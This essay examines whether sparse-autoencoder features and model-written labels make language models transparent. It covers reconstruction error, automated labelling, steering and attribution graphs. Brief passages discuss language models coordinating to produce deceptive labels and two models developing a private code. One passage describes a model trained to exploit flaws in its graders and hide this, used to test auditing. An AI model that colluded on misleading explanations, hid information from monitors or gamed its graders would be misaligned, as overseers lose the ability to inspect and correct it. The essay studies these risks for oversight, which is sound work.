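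Their simulation is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. They built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Four designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9%.

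Stability across seeds is a better test of features than readable labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights and confirmed Heap and colleagues' finding that features of such a model can get high label scores. But hardly any of these features were stable across seeds, whereas about half were in the trained model. This difference is the best evidence here that many features of trained models reflect something learned. It doesn't show that the model uses each feature as a unit, because dictionaries trained from different seeds use the same loss and could all make the same mistake, such as absorbing "starts with S" into "short".

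### Does there have to be one right list?

Some researchers have hoped, as Paulo and Belrose describe it, to identify every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as that "a model will never lie". This depends on the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a model computes consists of features, each a direction with a meaning that people can understand on its own. The successes of dictionary methods support only the weaker hypothesis that models represent *many* things this way.

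There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. A model that adds 57 and 68 may need to keep track of a carried 1, which matches nothing in the prompt or the answer and makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure. A model may also follow a rule without having a feature for it. Most English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus" but can't state a rule about adjectives, and a model could get the order right through the combined effect of many weights. Concepts also have no natural level of detail. A larger dictionary could replace "dog" with a feature for every breed without explaining any more about what the model does with them.

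Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true decomposition on more general grounds. Philosophers who study mechanisms have long pointed out that biologists explain the same organism through its organs, cells or molecules. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation, and in another explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Since none of these levels is the real one, Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

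This makes the objection from splitting much weaker, because if "base64" and "digits in base64" are both useful, nobody has to choose between them. It doesn't help with absorption, because a feature that doesn't activate on "short" will mislead anyone who uses it to find words that start with S, whatever level they are working at. It also doesn't defend features that score just as well on a random network.

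Williams and colleagues also distinguish two things that researchers call a feature: the *vehicle*, which is the direction inside the model, and the *content*, which is what the direction stands for. In the absorption example, the content "starts with S" has at least two vehicles in that dictionary, so a reader who has found one may wrongly assume that it is the only one. An overseer therefore needs evidence that researchers know every place where a model represents some content, which is stronger than evidence that the model represents it at all.

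Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a promising feature should check whether the same computation also appears in a larger subspace, and whether a smaller part is enough to explain it. These checks take more work than reading a label, but they would have exposed the gap in the "starts with S" feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a perfect set of labels would not cover the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. This error made up about 11% of the variation in activations for the main dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, and 15% for a dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 with 160 active features.

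To measure how much this matters to the model, researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstructions and let the model carry on. If L is the model's normal prediction error, L_rec is its error with the reconstructions, and L₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations, then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_rec) / (L₀ − L).

Leask and colleagues report 91.5% for their smallest GPT-2 dictionary and 98.0% for their largest, which has 128 times as many features. One of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, with about 16,000 features, reached 98.3%.

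These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the baseline is a model with a layer replaced by zeros, which practically destroys it. Suppose the normal error is 3 and the error with zeros is 12. Recovering 98% of the difference leaves an error of 3.18, so the model typically gives the correct next word about a sixth less probability than it would with the original layer. The figures also come from small models with one layer replaced, and replacing several layers at once would probably do more damage.

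In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and between 70 and 95% of the variation in its size, so the error is not just random noise. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same words as smaller ones.

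Some of this error probably consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, which a larger dictionary could add. The part that the linear formula could not predict is more worrying. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features stayed the same. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one for this part produced worse reconstructions and less interpretable features. Yet leaving this part out harmed the model's predictions in proportion to the part's size, so it contains information that the model uses.

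Searching for the best feature activities on each input, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced this persistent part only slightly. Predicting it with help from the dictionaries of earlier layers worked better, but neither method eliminated it. If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will add labels but never cover everything.

Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but that their dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The obvious explanation is that the dictionary was too small. Another possibility is that the strong feature hypothesis is false and the model represents some boroughs without a separate direction for each, in which case no dictionary would list them all. Either way, a reader who searched the labels for a missing borough would be wrong to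 conclude that the model had no information about it.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, all four designs recovered the most common features and missed almost all the rare ones, because a feature that seldom appears contributes little to the average error.

### Why overseers should worry more than scientists

A scientist who wants to know how a model represents bridges can study only the features for bridges. Her findings will be incomplete, but that doesn't make them false. An overseer, however, usually wants to conclude that something is *absent*, for example that the model is not planning to deceive its user. A list of harmless features doesn't establish this, because the unlabeled part of the activation could still represent such a plan.

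High average scores don't offer much reassurance either. Suppose a model prepares to do something dangerous on one token in a million, and the dictionary misses this so badly that the prediction error on that token rises by 10. The average error would rise by 0.00001, too little to notice in a score such as 98%. Ordinary training text may not contain any such tokens, in which case nothing in training would lead the dictionary to learn a feature for them.

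Overseers can at least measure how much of the activation the features miss. In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to the activation so that using the dictionary did not change what the model did. An overseer could do the same and record the size of the error on each input. An unusually large error would be a reason to look more closely, but a small error would not rule out a problem, because the signal that matters may also be small.

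## Does labelling by another model move the opacity there?

Even a perfect dictionary of features would be only a numbered list of directions, and each direction would still need a description in words. When there are millions of features, another language model almost always writes the descriptions, and nobody can fully explain how that model works either. For an overseer who knows a feature only by its label, the opacity may have moved to the model that wrote the label.

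*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), a paper on medical AI, makes this objection in its general form. Durán, a philosopher, had earlier worked with Formanek to rewrite Humphreys's definition of opacity.

### The displacement argument

Suppose that A is a program that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma, another cancer or harmless. Nobody can follow its calculations, so a hospital adds an interpreting procedure, P, which relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's verdict and displays the result as a heatmap or a decision tree. The argument then has five steps:

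1. A is opaque.
2. P is supposed to show how A reaches its verdicts.
3. A doctor who believes P needs grounds for thinking that it describes A correctly, and an appealing picture is not such a ground.
4. For all the doctor knows, P is as opaque as A. It may group cases misleadingly or ignore variables that mattered.
5. The doctor is therefore justified in calling A transparent only if P is transparent too, so the question about A has become a question about P.

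The first four steps seem right, but the fifth is too strong. The doctor needs good evidence that P is accurate, and understanding P is only one way to get it. Another is to compare P's output with known answers. Durán and Jongsma accept such evidence for A, since they think doctors may trust an opaque program that has proved reliable. If reliability is enough for A, it should be enough for P. The fifth step would also start a regress if read strictly, because any procedure that explained P would itself need explaining.

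They concede part of this when they list transparency among the things that contribute to a program's reliability. This still leaves the weaker but important conclusion that P is one more thing that can be wrong, and that the evidence for P has to come from somewhere else.

### What carries over to dictionaries

For a language model, the two main parts of P are the dictionary's encoder and the labelling model, and the labelling model is the more opaque of the two. The encoder is a short formula, so anyone with the weights can recompute how active a feature is on a given text, though people can't explain why training produced those directions. The labelling model is opaque in the same way as the model under study, and is often larger. So the fourth step of the argument is more than a possibility here.

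In the medical example, P is supposed to explain A's verdicts. A label only has to describe the texts that activate one feature, so it is easier to test. But while a biopsy can eventually show whether a mole was cancerous, nobody has a list of the true meanings of a model's features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call the result a "self-referential" loop, in which language models both write and evaluate the labels with little human oversight.

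Suppose the labelling model writes "errors in code" for a feature that responds to any code. By the test for relocation, the opacity has moved to the labelling model if an overseer could find this mistake only by relying on a language model again.

### How models write and score labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 passages on which the neuron was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short label describing what the passages had in common. GPT-4 then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of some further passages. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

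*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this scoring to dictionary features, which scored far higher than directions found by comparable methods. It also reports that GPT-4's descriptions had come very close to the average quality of descriptions written by people from similar data.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of Bills's best labels, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neuron activated on only 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and the label covered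 half of the examples that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" stayed inactive on a sentence about Thursday but activated on one about Philadelphia.

Within this top group, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure of accuracy, so a higher score was no sign of a better label. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Bills's team scored each label on ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a fraction p of all passages contain it, the probability is

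1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the false label gets a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

The neurons may be part of the problem, since no short label can fit a neuron with several unrelated meanings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled dictionary features instead. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, read 40 short passages with the activating words marked and wrote a label. A model then took two kinds of test using only the label. In *detection*, it had to pick out the passages that activated the feature. In *fuzzing*, it saw passages with some words marked and had to judge whether those words activated the feature.

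They scored the labels of more than 500 features, testing each on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, with the active ones spread evenly from weak to strong activation. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. A typical label was informative but still led to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection, not much better than guessing.

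A better labelling model might not help much. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as Llama's, and both scored similarly to labels written by a person. This suggests that much of the error comes from features that have no accurate short description, or from the choice of passages, rather than from a weakness specific to the labelling model.

A feature's label can depend on which passages the labelling model was given, and a reader can't tell from the label which ones those were. When Llama was given only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it was given passages from the feature's whole activation range, it added "buff" and the television series *Buffy*, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54, and the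 label changed from one about food and leftovers to a vague remark about prepositions and articles.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 of the labels. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores, so the automatic scores roughly follow human judgement. The fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. One label, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it described the right kind of word but was too vague about where the word had to occur.

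### More models in the loop

Newer methods try to fix these weaknesses, mostly by adding more models. Kim and colleagues collected labels from three language models for each of 16,384 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary. They treat agreement as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists do when several people independently categorise the same interviews. The labels for a feature often contradict one another, which a reader with only one label would never learn. But agreement is weaker evidence here than it would be among people with different backgrounds, because the models may share biases. Kim and colleagues recognise this and add three kinds of score, but one of the labelling models also produces two of them.

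Their system also distinguishes failures of the labelling model from failures of the dictionary. A low score may mean that the labelling model missed a pattern of spelling or topic, in which case researchers can ask for a new label. It may also mean that the feature responds to unrelated texts, and then no label will help. Experts inspect a selection of features, and a classifier much simpler than a language model extends their verdicts to the rest. So for most features, even the human check relies on another program.

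*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two models from different companies to test each other's labels on articles that neither used to write the labels. The test also includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Randomly chosen inactive passages are usually about unrelated subjects, so the label "sport" could pass an ordinary test for a feature that represents one position in American football. The same label would do badly once the inactive passages included some about other football players.

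Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, removed the passages altogether. They trained Gemma 3 models to write a label from only a feature's direction, added to the model's own activations. The best version's labels agreed with existing ones for 52 to 81% of new features, depending on the test set. However, language models had written the existing labels, filtered them for training, and judged whether the new ones agreed. Meng and colleagues warn that their system may inherit errors from the labels it learned from.

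Disagreement with the existing label doesn't always count against the new one. The existing label for one feature was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model wrote "forever". The feature was consistently most active on the word "forever", so the new label was more precise. Settling this required reading the passages, because the new label would have scored as a failure or a success depending on how strict the judge was.

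The worst case for oversight is a labelling model that deliberately misleads people. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. Adding more models is a poor defence if they are likely to cooperate, or to make the same mistakes as the model under study.

### Testing a label without understanding its author

A good reply to the displacement argument is to treat automatic labels as hypotheses, which Ronge and colleagues say Anthropic's researchers have suggested. A hypothesis can pass or fail a fair test even if it comes from a guess or from a source that nobody understands.

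*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed a test. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit the label did not activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart did. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but texts with such verbs did not activate it because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone could repeat either test by writing a few sentences, running the model and checking the feature's activation. They would need the dictionary's formula, but would not have to trust the model that wrote the label.

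Checking a label this way can reveal the labelling model's mistakes without that model's help, so the opacity has not simply moved there. But writing texts that fit a label shows only whether the label is too broad. To find out whether it is too narrow, a tester has to look at what else activates the feature, as Huang and colleagues did.

Errors on rare texts are harder to detect. A label that is wrong about 3% of passages will still pass a test of 100 random passages about one time in 20, so a perfect result is good evidence only against error rates above roughly 3%. By the same reasoning, ruling out an error rate of one in a million would take about three million passages without a mistake. The passages would also have to resemble the conversations the overseer cares about, which web pages may not.

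Some features are rarely or never active in a test sample. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text. In a dictionary with about 131,000 features, 30% of the features in an average layer were active fewer than 200 times and 15% were never active. With a different collection of text, only 1% were never active. A researcher who used the first collection would have had no examples to use for labelling or testing many of these features.

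Checking a label takes less skill than writing one. A person who would never have guessed that a feature responds to film titles can easily confirm it. But checking costs more, because a trustworthy check needs many passages. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $200 to label a million features with Llama and about $6,800 to score the labels with fuzzing. Scoring them word by word with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the older method, would cost about $2.2 million.

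These prices are for checks by language models. People typically inspect only about a hundred features per study, as Kim and colleagues point out. The reply therefore works best for the few labels on which an important decision depends. For most of the others, the only evidence that the labelling model was right is a check by another language model, so the displacement argument still applies to them.

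### Descriptions without a dictionary

If the steps from activation to dictionary to label can each go wrong, one might try to skip some of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe an activation directly in a few paragraphs of text. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the share of the variation they recover is

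1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

The systems Anthropic evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike a dictionary, which has a fixed list of features, the description can contain anything that fits in the available text.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it began to answer. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

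Reconstruction seems to provide the independent check that ordinary labels lack, since a description with no information about the activation wouldn't help the reconstructor. But the two models could still develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

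But a false description can still be informative to a reader who knows how it errs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that these systems can produce such descriptions. Before the main training, Anthropic's method teaches both models with summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be thinking about a text. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, these were replaced with deliberately false summaries. The resulting system still recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% after normal summaries, although another model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be plausible.

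The normal version did not do well either. During the main training, its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%, while reconstruction improved. One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps the reconstructor far more than the rest of the description does.

Those figures come from a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. With the system for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger share of the claims was judged correct: 64% of those about a text's theme, 28% of those about people or other named things, and 24% of those about details. Yet that system recovered 61% of the variation, less than the small systems did, so better reconstruction does not mean that more of the claims are true.

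Reconstruction is also only a weak guide to whether a single claim is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted true claims from descriptions, reconstruction got worse on average than when they deleted false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. They recommend looking for themes, especially those that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They based this advice on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. It is uncertain whether the advice also works for claims about what the model was thinking, because nobody can compare those with the thought itself.

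The method shortens the chain, because it needs no dictionary, example passages or separate labelling step, but it relies more on a full-sized language model, whose output is harder to check. A dictionary feature keeps the same direction and formula on every text, so a test of its label remains useful for later texts. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description each time, with new claims to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the describing model "fundamentally a black box". They can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and the model may add inferences of its own.

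### The comparison with instruments

Doctors use MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how the scanners work. Durán and Jongsma mention this to show that doctors can be responsible for decisions they make with opaque programs. A defender of automatic labels can use the same example to argue that an overseer may rely on a labelling model, just as a doctor may rely on a scanner.

One difference is that the doctor relies on physicists and engineers who understand the scanner and can explain how it produces an image and what false images to expect. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an overseer who relies on its labels has no such expert to ask.

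This would matter less if people could calibrate the labelling model by checking its labels against known answers. Most features have no known answer, but researchers can create one by training a model to hide a behaviour and then looking for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been taught to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that grade models during training, and to hide this. They asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with the model. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the underlying cause even without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

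This is better evidence than reconstruction accuracy, because the researchers already knew the answer. But a goal that researchers have trained into a model may look quite different inside it from one that arose by accident. The result also depended on which layer they examined. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model showed that the model was exploiting flaws in its graders. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included some of the individual flaws but not the motive that connected them. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to choose, but an overseer looking for an unknown problem would not.

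## What kind of understanding do labelled features give?

Someone who reads an accurate, hand-checked label knows what sort of text activates the feature. She may still not understand why the model gave a particular answer, much as the super-scientist Susan could check every step of a simulation and be unable to explain its result. So far, researchers have used labelled features to roughly control what a model writes about and to explain some individual answers convincingly. There is much less evidence that features help predict what a model will do in untested cases.

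### What a person who understands can do

Beisbart takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, who in 2016 described it as a set of abilities. If p is an outcome and q is its explanation, someone who understands why p can

- follow an explanation of p that another person gives
- explain p in her own words
- conclude from q that p, or that probably p
- conclude from q*, a slightly changed version of q, that p*, a slightly changed version of p
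- give q as the explanation when she learns that p
- give q* as the explanation when she learns that p*.

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" with "Austin", and the explanation is that features for Texas and for capitals were active and together made "Austin" likely. Anyone who has read this explanation can repeat it, rephrase it and connect it with the answer, so Beisbart finds these abilities uninteresting in such a reader.

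The demanding abilities are inferring how the answer would change if its causes changed, for example if the Texas features were half as active, and inferring what would have had to be different for the model to answer "Houston". Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, so features could improve someone's understanding without completing it.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, connect understanding with intelligibility. Roughly, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing the exact calculations. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. By this standard, a description of a model in terms of features would be intelligible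 to a researcher who could tell roughly from looking at it what the model was about to do.

Johannes Lenhard's "pragmatic understanding" requires less. Scientists who run a simulation many times with small changes can learn how it behaves and how to control it, even though they can't follow how its equations lead to its results. Control is the easiest of these achievements to test with features, since a researcher can raise a feature's activity and read the model's output.

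### Steering with a coffee feature

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used 32 existing dictionaries, one for each layer, each with about 33,000 features. They adopted the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's standard that part of a model represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is in the input *and* changing it changes the concept's role in the output. A reader could use a feature that met only the first condition to learn what the text was about, but not to control the output.

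They began with a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. They then steered the model with a coefficient that sets how far to raise or lower the feature, where 0 changes nothing. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. With a coefficient of 2, it wrote about coffee. Another prompt was about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. With a coefficient of −2, the model stopped mentioning coffee in its answer and described a vague health product instead.

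Raising some abstract features also worked. Raising one for regret and mourning made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" as a sad story. Raising one for lists made it describe photosynthesis in a labelled list.

The basic claims therefore held up on a different model, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Features with the same label could also behave differently. Three features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, activated on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects on the output. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues reduced its activation and gave the model a sentence about five people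 lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

The effect of steering strength was hard to predict. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Raising a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed this to soccer, with some basketball, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature for the effects of coffee on health gave coffee as the favourite drink at 5, but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. At 8 the grammar began to break down. At 2, 5 and 10, a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Someone who knew the labels, and even the effect of one coefficient, could not have inferred the effect of the next. Inferring that effect would be a very simple case of the forward inference on Hills's list.

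The labels didn't fully describe how context affected the features. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature for exposure to hazards also activated on photographic exposure, and lowering it removed the word "exposure" from an answer about camera settings.

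Labels were also a poor guide to choosing between similar features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, with labels mentioning, for example, cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to fit each label and compared the features' activity on them, scaled so that the features were comparable. The intended feature had the highest scaled activity for only two of the five sets.

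These examples don't establish how often steering fails. The researchers lacked the resources for a large survey, and they sampled the model's words partly at random, so a single switch from baseball to soccer may be partly due to chance. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use steering where safety depends on it. That seems right, because users would have no warning of which features fail.

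In follow-up work at Anthropic in 2024, Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's score on a broad test of knowledge. This result is less reassuring than it may seem because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, a feature with no effect at all would also leave the score intact.

### Is steering better than asking?

Examples can't settle how features compare with other ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It takes 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model from the labels of Google's dictionary features, then steers the models towards a concept while they carry out ordinary instructions.

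Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A response with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent response that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores nothing, so a model that could only talk about the Golden Gate Bridge would do badly.

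Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). Sparse autoencoders did worse than both, and worse than a much simpler method, in which researchers average the activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and shift the model's activations in the resulting direction. This method was also better at detecting whether a concept was present. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept.

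The comparison has a weakness, because a feature with a wrong label would fail even if it steered perfectly towards something else. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore relabelled features using people's own classifications. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its label if the feature was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that another test suggested would have little effect on the output, and kept only the best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

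With these changes, steering the model with features worked almost as well as a standard form of finetuning, but still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

Their result shows that poor labels and poorly chosen steering strengths can hide a feature's usefulness. It doesn't show that a typical feature steers well, because they selected features partly for their likely effect. Their method also loses some of what made dictionaries attractive. It finds features using topics that people have tagged in posts, such as baseball, so it can't label a feature for something nobody has thought to tag.

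Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's true label, because it is a causal experiment. But lowering the "coff" feature on prompts about hot drinks would probably have suppressed the word "coffee" and seemed to confirm the wrong label. The experiment is informative only if it includes cases, such as the funeral, where rival labels lead to different predictions.

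Features give some pragmatic understanding in Lenhard's sense, but mainly to researchers who have tried a feature at several strengths and on varied prompts, not to someone who has only read its label. Being able to control a model also proves little about its transparency, since a person can steer it very well by writing "mention baseball" in a prompt without knowing anything about how it works inside.

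### Tracing a single answer

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how features influenced one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), both from Anthropic, use attribution graphs to trace these influences.

The researchers first build a *replacement model*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the model's MLPs, and put it in the place of the MLPs. The attention heads stay as they are. For a particular prompt, the researchers then record where each attention head looked in the original model and hold this fixed. They also add an error term at each layer and word. If y is what the original MLP produced and ŷ is the transcoder's copy, the error term is

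e = y − ŷ.

With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the features are right. They prevent the features' errors from carrying into later parts of the calculation, and they show how much the features fail to explain. In the graph, an error term can influence later features but has no label and no causes, so the graph explains little when most of the influence on an answer comes from error terms.

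With the attention patterns fixed, the researchers can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one's score. They then remove the weakest connections and group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting graph leads from the words of the prompt, through groups of features, to the model's answer.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, summarises the graph for the prompt about Dallas. Features for capitals and for states became active, followed by one for Texas, which made "Austin" more likely. The model seems to have computed an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

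They tested the explanation on the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a list of active features, because the graph supported a prediction about what would happen when the features were changed, and the prediction was correct. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found features for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals when a model had to name the capital of the state where Bryant played basketball. Ronge and colleagues object that this showed only that the features were active, not how they interacted.

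A researcher who has this graph can therefore make at least one of Hills's forward inferences. The graph is also fairly intelligible in de Regt's sense, since she can see what swapping the state should do without calculating anything. The backward inference is harder because the graph leaves out features that were inactive on this prompt, and she may need to know about those to say what would have made the model answer "Houston".

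Most graphs are not this clear. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also applies to only one prompt. If the wording changes, the attention heads may attend to different tokens, and the connections the researchers held fixed may no longer apply.

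The first graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they didn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap, one of the larger ones, by explaining where a head attends through pairs of features, one at the word it attends from and one at the word it attends to. This helps when the important step is finding the right word, but it adds many more connections for a reader to interpret.

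### Do the parts combine?

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys explained why opacity can deprive scientists of understanding. With traditional models, they could break the path from inputs to outputs into modular steps, each acceptable both individually and in combination with the others. A feature's label can at best help them judge the individual steps. Whether the steps are acceptable in combination depends on how the features interact.

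A feature's contribution in an attribution graph can differ from the effect of removing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" is active only if its score is above 4.5. The Texas features contribute 3 to the score, a feature for capitals contributes 2 and an error term contributes 1. The total is 6, so the feature is active at 6, and an attribution graph would assign half of that to the Texas features. Switching off the Texas features lowers the score to 3, so the feature drops to 0. Switching off only the feature for capitals lowers the score to 4, and the feature again drops to 0. Either removal lowers the feature's activation by 6, although the contributions were 3 and 2.

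The contributions correctly describe what happened on this prompt. They are misleading only when used to predict what would happen without one of the features, which is what understanding requires. Ronge and colleagues call switching off each feature in turn the gold standard for measuring its influence, and note that the approximation that takes less compute misses effects that don't simply add up. But switching off features one at a time doesn't test combinations. With 300 active features, that method takes 300 removals, while testing every pair would take another 44,850.

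Philosophers have had a similar argument about climate models, which have separate modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and so on. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this modularity doesn't let scientists understand a model one module at a time. Scientists adjust the modules to one another until the whole model works, so each module's behaviour comes to depend on the others and on past adjustments. When a model does badly, scientists often can't tell which module caused the problem.

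Newman draws a different conclusion in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*. He argues that any opacity in simulations comes from poor software engineering, not from the limits of the human mind. Developers who fail to manage errors and keep their programs maintainable build up "technical debt", problems that someone will have to deal with later. He considers the trouble that Lenhard and Winsberg describe to be one result of this debt, which better practice could avoid.

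Even if Newman is right about climate models, his remedy doesn't carry over easily to language models. Good engineers can keep modules apart because they write them, but nobody wrote the parts of a language model, and training rewards whatever improves its predictions, however tangled. A dictionary is trained afterwards, and its features are a list of candidate modules for a system that nobody designed to have any. A better dictionary may improve the list, but it doesn't make the model more modular.

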